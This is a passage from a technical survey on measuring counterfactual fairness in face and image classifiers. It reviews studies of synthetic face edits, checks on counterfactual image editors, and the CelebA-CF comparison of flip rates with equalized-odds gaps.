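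The flip rate is the only one of the four measures in which opposite changes cannot cancel, so it is the closest to the requirement that each person's decision stay the same. However, it misses shifts that do not cross the threshold. For photograph 4 alone, it would be zero despite a drop of 0.30. Averaging the absolute shifts, which gives 0.15 here, avoids both cancellation and the threshold but also counts every small disturbance that the editor causes. Reporting gains and losses separately, as Denton and colleagues did, shows the direction of the changes without hiding how many people are affected.

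### Synthetic faces and the parliamentarians

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) returned to the question about skin colour. They trained two 50-layer convolutional networks to classify gender, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. On their copy of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, both networks made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had.

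They then built a test set of synthetic faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. People rated 5,000 random faces for gender, skin colour, hair length and other attributes. From these ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a linear model for each attribute, whose normal vector n<sub>j</sub> points in the direction of its fastest increase. These vectors overlapped, and shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. They therefore replaced each with a corrected direction v<sub>j</sub> that satisfies

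$$v_j \cdot n_k = 0 \quad \text{for every other attribute } k.$$

A step along v<sub>j</sub> leaves the predicted value of every other attribute unchanged, provided the linear models are right.

From each of 1,000 starting points, the researchers generated eight matched faces, one for every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Because the edits did not always work, five people rated each face on each attribute, and these ratings replaced the intended values. For example, one face was meant to look female but counted as male because the raters saw a man. The two rounds produced about 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200 in total. Removing pictures that looked fake or ambiguous, and those of children and teenagers, left 5,335 faces.

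Since every face had a rated gender, the researchers could compare error rates instead of counting how often predictions flipped. Both classifiers made more mistakes on women with short hair than on women with long hair. They showed no consistent difference in error rates between light and dark skin. The researchers also fitted a regression that predicts the classifier's errors from all rated attributes together. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, while skin colour had a negligible effect.

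They attribute the conflict with the parliamentary portraits to a correlation between hair length and skin colour in those portraits, where almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that takes short hair as a sign of a man will then make more mistakes on the dark-skinned women even if it ignores skin colour. The portrait results suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, but the synthetic-face results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

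Balakrishnan and colleagues obtained this result with two classifiers they trained themselves. It makes the same explanation plausible for the commercial systems, but they did not test those systems on the synthetic faces. Whatever the cause of the original disparity, the women in the portraits were still misclassified more often.

Skin colour may also have a hidden effect. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not account for them. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings may have reduced errors on dark-skinned women and so masked any increase caused by dark skin. Similarly, the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which probably explains why long hair did not increase the errors on men.

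*Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) did find an effect when it varied skin colour in faces. Classifiers tended to rate people with lighter skin as more feminine, and people with redder skin as more smiling. This result and the previous one can both be true, because a score may move towards "male" without crossing the threshold and causing an error. The classifiers and editing methods also differed, so neither result shows how gender classifiers behave in general.

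### Testing whether two faces match

A face recognition model converts each face into a list of numbers and classifies two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. The usual counterfactual test does not fit this task because changing someone's race or sex may also change who they appear to be. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) therefore compares error rates between matched groups.

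One study used EG3D, a GAN that models the face in three dimensions and so allows exact control of its pose. From each of 100 starting codes, the study generated six faces, a man and a woman of each of three races (white, Black and East Asian). Varying each face's pose, lighting, age and expression gave 10,200 images. The study formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender.

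None of these faces belonged to a real person, so the correct answers had to come from human judgement. Nine people judged each pair on a scale from "likely same" to "likely different". Liang and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest judgements, averaged the other five, and applied a cutoff. Including the ratings of single images, the experiment used 555,000 human annotations.

They tested three publicly available convolutional networks and measured two error rates:

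$$\text{false non-match rate} = \frac{\text{same-person pairs rejected}}{\text{same-person pairs}}, \qquad \text{false match rate} = \frac{\text{different-person pairs accepted}}{\text{different-person pairs}}.$$

All three had their lowest errors on white faces. When the pose varied, one did much worse on Black women than on any other group. When age varied, all three did worst on Black men. Changes in lighting produced smaller differences between groups. Hair was a possible confounder because two faces from the same starting code often had nearly identical hairstyles. However, removing the hair gave similar trends.

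These differences could come from the generator instead of the recognition models. If EG3D generates Black or East Asian faces with less variety, two supposedly different people will look more alike, and any model will confuse them more often. Liang and colleagues used human judgements of the pairs to check for this and found no statistical difference between groups. But they could not ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world, and people usually recognise members of their own group more accurately.

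Another weakness is that Liang and colleagues derived the directions for race and gender from labels that a neural network had given to 100,000 generated faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues had mostly avoided such labels, because a classifier's own biases can pass into the edits and then into the test.

*CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) is a newer dataset of generated face pairs that differ in features such as beards, glasses or makeup. It used automated checks to reject pairs in which something else had changed. Without those checks, error rates rose for most combinations of feature and demographic group in all six recognition systems tested, and they rose significantly for facial hair and face coverings. Some of a system's apparent sensitivity to a beard may therefore be sensitivity to other changes introduced by the editing.

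They think Liang and colleagues had limited control over such changes in their face images. Smiling is the only feature that both datasets vary, and the recognition model ArcFace performed differently on it between the two datasets for some demographic groups. Because the two datasets contain entirely different faces, the comparison cannot show which result is closer to the truth.

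## Measurements of the editors: what else changes in the picture

An editor's mistakes can look like a classifier's bias, as the unfiltered pairs in CounterFace showed, so a tester needs to measure the editor too. Because no photograph of the true counterfactual exists to compare with the editor's output, researchers check properties that every correct counterfactual must have and count unrequested changes.

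### Three checks that need no true counterfactual

Write T(x, a, a′) for the picture that an editor returns when it receives a photograph x, the person's actual attributes a and the requested attributes a′. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derived three checks from axioms that hold in every structural causal model:

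- Composition: a null edit, which requests the attributes the person already has, returns the original, so T(x, a, a) = x.
- Reversibility: changing the attributes and then changing them back recovers the original, so T(T(x, a, a′), a′, a) = x.
- Effectiveness: the edited picture shows the requested attributes, so h(T(x, a, a′)) = a′, where h reads the attributes off a picture.

To score composition, the tester applies m null edits in a row and measures the distance d from the original:

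$$\text{composition}_m = d\big(x,\; T^{(m)}(x, a, a)\big).$$

Repeating the edit makes small errors visible. The distance can be the average difference between pixels or a perceptual distance, which compares the activations that the two pictures produce in a pretrained network. Reversibility uses the same distances, measured after making an edit and then undoing it. For effectiveness, h is usually another classifier, and the score is its accuracy or its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections.

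Reversibility is a fair requirement only if each picture corresponds to exactly one value of the noise. A photograph of a clean-shaven man may not show what kind of beard he had, in which case no editor could restore it. Monteiro and colleagues say that in most real settings it is hard to know whether this condition holds. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest stricter versions of composition, such as requiring that changing two attributes one after the other give the same picture as changing both at once.

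An editor can score perfectly on some of these checks and still be useless. Monteiro and colleagues showed this on coloured handwritten digits by including two deliberately bad editors.

| Editor | Distance after one null edit | Requested digit appears |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the original unchanged | 0 | 10.5% |
| Draws a new picture from a random code | 19.0 | 97.1% |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.0 | 98.7% |
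| GAN | 4.9 | 94.3% |

After ten null edits, the autoencoder's distance had grown to 17.4, so its output was almost as far from the original as a newly drawn digit. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that returns the original unchanged gets a perfect score on both composition and reversibility. It concludes that the scores identify a best editor only when one editor does best on all three.

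Perfect scores on all three would still not determine the counterfactual, since the shift and the rotation in the two-number example would both get them.

### How well editors of faces and brain scans do

On photographs, improving the result of one check tends to worsen the result of another. Monteiro and colleagues edited celebrity faces with an autoencoder that has 42 latent variables. When they kept all 42 from the original photograph, smiling edits had an F1 score of 0.85 and the null edit had a distance of 3.7. Keeping only eight raised the F1 score to 0.93 but also raised the distance to 20.9.

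*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of editor under the same conditions. It left out reversibility because some edits cannot be undone, and added two measures. Realism compares the statistics of edited and real pictures, and minimality measures how far an edit moves the picture in a latent space. One editor was a hierarchical autoencoder, which has several layers of latent codes. The table gives results for CelebA faces with a causal graph over age, sex, beard and baldness. Lower is better for the distances and the realism score.

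| Editor | Perceptual distance, 1 null edit | 10 null edits | F1 for sex after a sex edit | F1 for age after a sex edit | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.282 | 0.412 | 0.909 | 0.782 | 59.4 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 0.122 | 0.240 | 0.949 | 0.893 | 35.7 |
| GAN | 0.276 | 0.490 | 0.982 | 0.710 | 27.9 |

The GAN scored best on both changing the person's sex and realism, but it was the worst at keeping the person's age. Melistas and colleagues also saw it alter facial features and backgrounds even in null edits. The hierarchical autoencoder preserved the most, but it failed at 256 by 256 pixels. Its advantage would not have shown in average pixel differences, which were nearly the same for all three editors after one null edit.

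In medical images, damage from editing can resemble disease. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) also found that a hierarchical autoencoder did best on composition and GANs did worst. When the researchers repeatedly changed an attribute and changed it back, one GAN enlarged the ventricles, which also grow as a patient loses brain tissue. A diagnostic classifier might well respond to that enlargement.

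### Why effectiveness cannot choose between two successful editors

Effectiveness depends only on h's output for the edited picture, so the theorem by Vishnubhatla and colleagues about editors that deliver exactly the requested attributes applies to it directly. Two such editors get the same score, however different their pictures are.

Real editors get different scores because no pretrained editor makes every requested change exactly. According to Vishnubhatla and colleagues, the difference in scores shows how much of the requested change each editor failed to make. It does not show which picture is closer to the counterfactual.

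In one experiment, they trained a single flow model on CelebA and used it in several ways. When it generated a new face with the requested attributes, without using the photograph, the F1 score for sex was 0.992. Two ways of editing the photograph scored 0.992 and 0.994, so this score can't show whether an edited picture is still of the same person.

The perceptual distance from the original separates these cases, at 0.517 for the stranger and about 0.33 for the edits. But it can also miss a fault. The same model produced much the same face for many requests, whoever was in the photograph, and the distances were similar to those of a proper edit. A tester can find this fault by comparing the edited pictures side by side.

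Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared inversion with direct editing on brain scans, as they had on faces, by using each to enlarge the ventricles. The inverting editor delivered 82% of the requested change, and the direct one 47%. When they edited the ventricles back to their original volume, the scan's perceptual distance from the original was 0.435 with the inverting editor and 0.047 with the direct one. The inverting editor also produced unstable pictures in 15 of 273 cases, while the direct one produced none. The better choice for a tester depends on whether a weak edit or a damaged scan would harm the test more.

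### Guidance and attribute amplification

Diffusion editors often use guidance to make weak edits stronger. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the picture with the requested attributes (ε<sub>a′</sub>) and without any attributes (ε<sub>∅</sub>). The editor then exaggerates the difference by a factor ω greater than 1:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\varnothing} + \omega\,(\varepsilon_{a'} - \varepsilon_{\varnothing}).$$

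Rasal and colleagues measured this trade-off on celebrity faces. In their model that uses only a noise map, increasing guidance from none to ω = 3 raised the F1 score for adding or removing glasses from 0.94 to 0.99. It also raised the average pixel error of a null edit from 0.034 to 0.196, and that of a round trip from 0.084 to 0.297. Adding their separate code for the picture's content preserved identity better at a given guidance strength, but usually made the edits slightly less effective.

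Guidance can also change attributes that the tester meant to keep, because ω multiplies the effect of the whole attribute list. Suppose the tester asks the editor to add glasses to a photo of an older man. The list still contains "old" and "male", so the editor may give him deeper wrinkles and a heavier jaw along with the glasses. If a classifier then changes its label because of the wrinkles, the tester will wrongly attribute the change to the glasses.

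*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) calls this attribute amplification, a term from Xia and colleagues (2024), and shows that it can occur even when the editor has a causal graph. It gives separate weights to separate groups of attributes, so that the editor can strengthen the requested change while leaving other attributes at normal strength. Xia and colleagues had seen the same fault in editors fine-tuned with attribute classifiers. Melistas and colleagues fine-tuned their hierarchical autoencoder for faces this way because it otherwise ignored the requested attributes. Some of the autoencoder's high F1 scores may therefore come from exaggerated features that classifiers recognise easily.

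### Changes that come from correlated training pictures

An editor can also change an attribute it was not asked to change, if that attribute nearly always occurs with the requested one in its training pictures. Monteiro and colleagues created this problem on purpose by giving each digit its own typical colour. An autoencoder trained on these pictures still drew the requested digit 97% of the time, so a tester who checked only the digit would have missed the problem. But the average error in hue rose from 1.3% to 10.7% of the colour scale, because the colour changed along with the digit.

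When 1% of the training digits had random colours, Monteiro and colleagues resampled the data to make colour and digit independent, and the error fell to 2.3%. Resampling depends on having examples that break the correlation, and CelebA has hardly any for some combinations, such as bearded women.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, asked two diffusion editors to add beards to women in CelebA. One of them, L-DVCE, follows the gradients of an external classifier. The other, C-VCE, has an internal layer of named concepts that the user can switch on or off. A separate classifier detected a beard in 74.8% of L-DVCE's pictures and in 1.3% of C-VCE's. (Oueslati and colleagues call this share the flip rate, but it measures effectiveness and has nothing to do with the output of a model under test.)

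L-DVCE left visible artefacts where it added facial hair. C-VCE suppressed the edit because it had learned that women in CelebA almost never have beards. Both results would mislead a fairness test. A classifier might react to L-DVCE's artefacts instead of the beard, and if its label stayed the same on C-VCE's pictures, the tester could not tell whether beards affect it.

C-VCE's beard edits still changed the pictures. The average pixel distance from the originals was 0.0182, compared with 0.0156 for its smile edits, 97.9% of which succeeded. A label could therefore flip on an edited picture of a woman who still has no beard, and the tester would record the flip as a response to a beard.

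Editors can also make the opposite mistake, making the requested change but altering something else too. Rasal and colleagues found in early experiments that adding or removing a smile sometimes removed hair or glasses. They reduced the problem by giving the editor four more labels, including "Male" and "Bald", and holding them fixed. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, studied a classifier of blond hair, a label that correlates with being female and wearing heavy makeup in CelebA. Methods that follow a single direction from one label to the other can change the hair and the apparent gender together. Their editor instead moves along one learned component at a time. When they rank components by their influence on a classifier, they count a flip only if the intended component demonstrably moved, which would exclude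 flips on suppressed edits like C-VCE's.

### When portrait editors change a person's race

General-purpose editors that follow written instructions make similar mistakes. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. They gave three openly available editors the same 20 instructions for each portrait, which produced 5,040 pictures. Half of the instructions described a job, such as company executive or cleaner, and the other half described vulnerabilities, such as using a wheelchair or needing free meals. None of them mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

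Seo and colleagues used two vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, to compare each edited portrait with its original. Each model scored the change in race from 1 (same) to 5 (complete change). The researchers averaged the two scores if they differed by at most one point and otherwise used the first model's score. A score of 3, defined as an ambiguous change in some features, was enough to count as a change in race.

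| Editor | Race changed, all portraits | White portraits | Most affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 13.4% | 1.3% | Indian, 18.5% |
| Step1X-Edit | 8.0% | 0.0% | Black, 15.1% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 9.2% | 1.7% | Southeast Asian, 15.8% |

These rates include doubtful cases because averages ending in a half are rounded up. A picture counted even if one model gave it a 3 and the other gave it a 2 ("very subtle"). Each group's rate is based on only 12 portraits.

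Thirty people rated 500 of the pictures, with three people rating each one. Their average scores for race change were close to the models'. For FLUX.2-dev, for example, the people averaged 1.52 and the models 1.62, although similar averages do not show that people and models agreed on individual pictures. The averages differed more for skin tone, which was scored on a scale where 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin. The models' averages ran from 3.46 to 3.64 and the people's from 3.18 to 3.22. The share of edits that the models rated as lightening the skin, 62% to 71%, may therefore be too high, though the human ratings also differed significantly between racial groups.

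Adding a description of the person's skin, hair and features to the instruction reduced the unwanted changes but also made the requested edits less successful. It is unclear how much the description helped. The reported reductions for FLUX.2-dev average 0.87 points over the seven groups, but the average score without the description was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62.

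Seo and colleagues did not ask the editors to change anyone's sex. If editors also make more unrequested changes to portraits of Indian people than of white people when asked to do so, they could distort a fairness test. A tester might find that changing sex flips a classifier's label more often for Indian people than for white people, and conclude that the classifier treats Indian women and men less equally than white women and men. The editor's unrequested changes alone could produce that difference.

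### The reconstruction control, worked through

On CelebA, Vishnubhatla and colleagues found that faces edited with an ordinary autoencoder were at a perceptual distance of about 0.28 from the originals. They attribute most of that distance to reconstruction error rather than to the requested change, which shows the need for the reconstruction baseline that Dash and colleagues used.

Suppose a tester edits 100 photographs. The classifier's label differs from its label for the original in 10 of the edited images and 6 of the reconstructions. The tester cannot tell from these two rates alone whether the same photographs are involved, so subtracting them does not establish that the edit itself accounts for 4%.

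Let k be the number of photographs in both groups. With two possible labels, the reconstruction and the edited image disagree when exactly one of them differs from the original, so the number of disagreements is

$$(10 - k) + (6 - k) = 16 - 2k.$$

| Photographs in both groups (k) | Reconstruction and edited image disagree |
|---|---|
| 6 | 4% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 0 | 16% |

The disagreement can be anywhere from 4% to 16%, and these limits also hold with more than two labels. If the groups were unrelated, k would average 0.6 and the disagreement 14.8%. Photographs close to the decision boundary probably flip easily for any reason, which would make the overlap larger, but we cannot calculate how much larger from the two rates. The tester therefore has to compare the labels for the reconstruction and the edited image directly. This takes no extra work, because the classifier has already labelled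 both.

The reconstruction control removes only the errors an editor makes when no change is requested. For some editors, these errors are very small. Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove that their direct editor leaves a picture's latent code unchanged when the requested attributes equal the actual ones. Its reconstructions then show the loss from compressing and decompressing the picture, but not the disturbance that a real edit may cause.

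### Other controls and what they miss

To address that gap, the tester could make an irrelevant edit of equal size, such as changing the colour of the wall behind the person by the same perceptual distance as the sex edit, and measure how often the label flips. If the wall and sex edits flip the label at similar rates, the classifier may just be sensitive to editing. Dash and colleagues' brightness edit, which flipped more labels than any change of skin or hair, worked as a rough control of this kind, although they did not match the sizes of the edits.

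| Control | What the tester compares | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Labels for the reconstruction and the edited image | Losses from compressing and redrawing the picture |
| Irrelevant edit of equal size | Flip rates for the sensitive attribute and for something unrelated | Sensitivity to any edit of that size |
| Second editor | Flip rates from two editors with different designs and training pictures | Faults peculiar to one editor |
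| Human ratings | Answers about whether the attribute changed, and what else did | Failed edits and visible side effects |

A second editor is most useful when it has little in common with the first. L-DVCE and C-VCE would give very different results for beards on women, so a tester using both would know that at least one was at fault. But two editors trained on CelebA may share the same faults, in which case their agreement is weak evidence.

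Human ratings are the only control in the table that checks the content of the picture directly. Jung and colleagues had people filter the edited pairs in their dataset, CelebA-CF. Automatic judges are cheaper but can score edits too high. In Seo and colleagues' study, the vision-language models rated the success of FLUX.2-dev's edits 4.63 out of 5 on average, while people rated the same pictures 3.86.

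All of these controls can fail to detect a correlated change that raters also miss. Suppose the training photographs show women in softer light than men, so an editor softens the light whenever it makes a face female. The reconstruction keeps the original light because it does not change the person's sex, and changing the colour of the wall does not soften the light either. A second editor trained on similar photographs has learned the same association. The raters see a convincing woman and either do not notice the light or take it for part of her appearance. If the classifier responds to soft light, the tester will mistakenly report a response to sex.

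The tester could measure the light in each pair of images directly, but only after suspecting that it differed. The same is true of the earrings, which nobody rated in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study.

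## Human-checked image pairs: counterfactual and group fairness compared

Human raters can catch many of an image editor's visible mistakes, so Jung and colleagues had a panel check their edited photographs of real people. They discarded every pair the panel rejected and published the rest as two test sets, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. The originals come from the test photographs of CelebA and of LFW, another public collection of faces from the internet. A tester can therefore measure a classifier's flip rate on the pairs and its error rates for men and women on the full test sets. Jung and colleagues used both measurements to test whether training a classifier to have a lower flip rate also brings its error rates for men and women closer together.

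### From 720 pairs to 230

The CelebA classifiers predicted whether a person had blond hair and the LFW classifiers whether a person was smiling, with sex as the sensitive attribute for both. CelebA's 19,962 test photographs include only 180 of blond men, according to *ExMap* (2024). Jung and colleagues wanted equal numbers of men and women with and without blond hair, which probably explains why they started with 720 pairs, four times 180. They made another 632 pairs from LFW.

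InstructPix2Pix was prompted to turn each man into a woman and each woman into a man. Five people then marked each image pair "correct" or "incorrect", and a pair was kept if at least three approved it. Their guidelines listed ten visual features: the shape of the jaw, chin, brow, cheekbones and Adam's apple, plus facial hair, skin texture, lip fullness, hairline and makeup. A correct edit changed some of these in the right direction and left the rest of the face unchanged. The review kept 230 CelebA pairs (32%) and 144 LFW pairs (23%).

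Jung and colleagues acknowledge that makeup is not a sex characteristic. They included it because most women in these collections wear makeup, and InstructPix2Pix tends to remove it when editing them to look like men. Without this exception, the panel would have rejected many pairs just because the makeup was gone.

On CelebA, the filter removed 80% of the pairs that began with a man and 57% of those that began with a woman. That leaves about 155 edits of women and 75 of men, so the CelebA-CF flip rate mostly reflects edits that turn a woman's photograph into a man's. Jung and colleagues report that most of the men in CelebA-CF are not blond, so fewer than 40 of the 180 blond men remain. For LFW, the removal rates they give, 70% and 69%, would leave about 190 pairs, not 144, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

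A second panel of five people checked the surviving pairs. By majority vote, the person's sex had changed correctly in all but eight of the CelebA pairs (96.52% correct) and all but two of the LFW pairs (98.61%). The panel also checked whether blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same, and found that on average they had in 95.98% of cases for CelebA and 93.75% for LFW. The raters could see the original labels on the screen, which may have made them more willing to agree that nothing had changed.

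The few failures matter because the classifiers also have to recognise blond hair and smiling. If the edit changed the hair colour in 4% of pairs, a perfect classifier would have a flip rate of 4%. Jung and colleagues report only the average over the three features, so we can't tell how far above zero a perfect classifier's flip rate would be.

### Fewer flips, but no smaller gap

Jung and colleagues trained 18-layer convolutional networks in several ways, four times each, and averaged the results. Augmentation adds edited copies of the training photographs to the training data. Counterfactual pairing also penalises a network for responding differently to a photograph x<sub>i</sub> and its edited version x′<sub>i</sub>:

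$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(x_i) - f(x'_i) \rVert^2,$$

where f is the list of scores that the network computes before it chooses a label. Group fairness was measured by the equalized-odds gap, which for two labels is

$$\text{gap} = \max_{y}\,\big|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)\big|.$$

The gap is the difference between men and women in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. The table gives accuracy and flip rate in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

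| Training | CelebA accuracy | CelebA flip rate | CelebA gap | LFW accuracy | LFW flip rate | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Augmentation | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.34 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |

Pairing cut the flip rate by three quarters on CelebA and by half on LFW, but the gap rose slightly on both. SenSeI, which trains a network to resist worst-case changes related to the sensitive attribute, reduced flips less and also had larger gaps (52.32 on CelebA and 9.23 on LFW). LASSI, a similar method, narrowed the gap on CelebA to 31.79 but barely changed the flip rate.

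The large CelebA gap must come from the ordinary network failing to label blond men as blond more often than blond women. The network mislabels 4.47% of the test photographs, or about 890. Even if all of these showed people of one sex without blond hair, the gap in false positives would be at most 12 points, so the 47-point gap must be among blond people. If the network missed blond women more often than blond men, a gap that large would require about 1,170 missed women, which is more than its total number of errors.

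The fall in the flip rate is well established for pairs of this kind. These are the approximate 95% margins, from the same formula that Themis uses:

| Network | Pairs that flip | Flip rate and margin |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | about 24 of 230 | 10.3% ± 3.9 |
| CelebA, pairing | about 6 of 230 | 2.5% ± 2.0 |
| LFW, ordinary | about 26 of 144 | 18.1% ± 6.3 |
| LFW, pairing | about 13 of 144 | 9.2% ± 4.7 |

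The same image editor produced both the training and the test images, as in Dash and colleagues' retraining experiment, so some of the improvement may come from networks learning to ignore the traces the editor leaves.

The rise in the gap is much less certain. With only 180 blond men, the CelebA gap has a margin of about 7 points, and the rise of 3.9 points amounts to seven men. Results also varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 5.57 points for ordinary training and 1.71 for pairing, so the rise is only about 1.3 standard errors. On LFW it is about 1.4. We can't conclude that pairing makes group fairness worse, but it clearly doesn't improve group fairness as much as it improves the flip rate. If it did, the CelebA gap would have fallen to about 12 points.

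### Why results for tables suggested otherwise

Earlier theory gave a reason to expect the two measures to improve together. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) start from the fact that a counterfactually fair predictor can use only the parts of the input that the attribute does not affect. Its predictions are equal between groups if those parts are not associated with the attribute, either overall or among people with the same true label. Whether those parts are associated with the attribute depends on why the attribute and the label are associated in the data.

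| Source of the association | Example | Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects which crimes the police report and prosecute, but not who commits them | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | A clinic has laboratory results mainly for patients who are ill or well off | Equalized odds |
| Selection on other inputs | A bank has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and their group | Calibration: among people with the same prediction, the same share of each group truly has the label |

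The equivalences require that no hidden factor affects both the attribute and the other variables. Anthis and Veitch consider this reasonable, because the other variables in a model do not usually cause a person's race or sex. They also assume that the attribute and the label do not affect each other, and that no two causal effects cancel exactly.

Anthis and Veitch tested the theory on the Adult census data with a simulated attribute. They built one dataset for each row of the table and trained a counterfactually fair predictor on it. The group difference that should be zero under the theory was at most 0.004 in every case, while the other differences ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. Jung and colleagues cite this as evidence that the conditions hold for some tabular datasets, but the evidence is weaker than that because Anthis and Veitch constructed the data to satisfy those conditions.

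CelebA looks roughly like the second row, since a collection of celebrities may include unusually many blond women. So if the conditions held, a counterfactually fair hair-colour classifier would satisfy equalized odds.

A related dispute concerns demographic parity, which requires a predictor to approve the same share of every group. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) proved that a counterfactually fair predictor meets this requirement if the background variables are independent of the attribute. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proved the same for a model of university admissions without hidden common causes. In that setting, unequal approval rates also rule out counterfactual fairness.

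Rosenblatt and Witter also argued the reverse, that a trivial change makes any predictor with equal approval rates counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that this is wrong. His counterexample standardises each person's score within their own group, so both groups have the same distribution of predictions. But the data do not show how strongly a person's actual score correlates with the score they would have had in the other group. If that correlation is below 1, changing the attribute changes people's positions within their group, and therefore their predictions. Rosenblatt and Witter avoid this problem only by treating the prediction as the person's background variable, which gives it a causal meaning it may not have.

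Even the direction that Silva accepts can fail for real tables. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that it treats the attribute as if a randomised trial had assigned it. For law school applicants, this means assuming that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who applied. But some of those men might never have applied if society discourages women from a career in law. Selection can therefore make the background variables depend on sex even if they do not in the general population. The contrast Jung and colleagues draw between tables and images is thus a matter of degree.

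The paper's figures indicate that the noise is not independent of sex among blond people in CelebA. If it were, the gap between blond men and blond women could not exceed the flip rate for blond people, by the limit derived earlier for approval rates. The pairing network flips on about six pairs in total. Six flips would give blond people the 51% flip rate that the gap requires only if CelebA-CF contained about a dozen blond people, which is very unlikely because half of the starting photographs showed blond people. So the photographs of blond men and women almost certainly differ in some way that the edit doesn't change and the network uses.

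### The hair-length theorem

Jung and colleagues propose hair length as one such difference. They do not count it as an effect of sex, so their edits should leave it unchanged, and a network can use it without producing a flip.

Their theorem divides a picture into the part that shows the label, x<sub>Y</sub>, the part that shows the sensitive attribute, x<sub>A</sub>, and the part that shows another feature G, here called g. The feature is associated with the attribute but not caused by it. The proof runs as follows:

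1. Write each group's rate of "blond" labels, among people with the same true label, as an average over the three parts of the picture.
2. Drop x<sub>A</sub>, because a counterfactually fair network gives the same output whatever its value.
3. Assume that x<sub>Y</sub> has the same distribution for men and women with the same true label, whatever the value of G.
4. The two groups' averages can now differ only because g has a different distribution in each group.
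5. The difference between the averages is at most the largest change in output that a change in g can cause.

In symbols, for any true label y and predicted label y′,

$$\text{difference} \;\le\; \sum_{x_Y} P(x_Y \mid Y=y)\, \max_{g,\,g'} \big|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid x_Y, g) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid x_Y, g')\big|.$$

If the network ignores G, the right side is zero and equalized odds holds. If it relies on G, the gap may or may not be large, because the theorem gives only an upper limit.

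Suppose that 95% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair. A network ignores the face but labels 90% of long-haired blond people "blond" and only 40% of short-haired ones. It then recognises 87.5% of the women and 45% of the men. For a feature with two values, the gap is simply the difference in how common the feature is, multiplied by its effect on the output:

$$(0.95 - 0.10) \times (0.90 - 0.40) = 0.425.$$

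The flip rate is zero if the edit preserves hair length, but the gap is 42.5 points. The theorem's limit in this example is 50 points.

Step 3 is questionable for this task. Short hair covers fewer pixels than long hair, so a picture of someone with short blond hair contains less evidence of hair colour. Part of the gap may therefore arise because blond hair is harder to see on men, rather than because the network treats long hair as a sign of blondness.

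### Testing the explanation on hair and on artificial noise

To test whether networks use hair length, Jung and colleagues changed it by hand in 160 CelebA photographs, 40 for each combination of sex and hair colour. They lengthened hair by painting strokes of its colour where it should grow, and shortened it by painting over it with the background colour. A diffusion editor called SDEdit then turned the strokes into realistic hair or background.

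They ran a cleaner version of the experiment on CIFAR-10B, which they made from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They merged the classes into two groups of five and used these as the labels. Random noise stood in for sex, and a change of contrast stood in for hair length. Because they added both themselves, they could control how often the two occurred together and did not need an editor to approximate the counterfactual. The figures below are for 80% agreement between noise and contrast. "G flips" is the percentage of predictions that change when only hair length or contrast changes.

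| Training | CelebA G flips | CelebA gap | CIFAR-10B flip rate | CIFAR-10B G flips | CIFAR-10B gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.27 | 47.10 | 17.90 | 21.38 | 27.46 |
| Pairing | 20.37 | 51.01 | 2.05 | 41.46 | 33.23 |
| Distillation | 10.85 | 13.23 | 2.85 | 11.66 | 7.30 |

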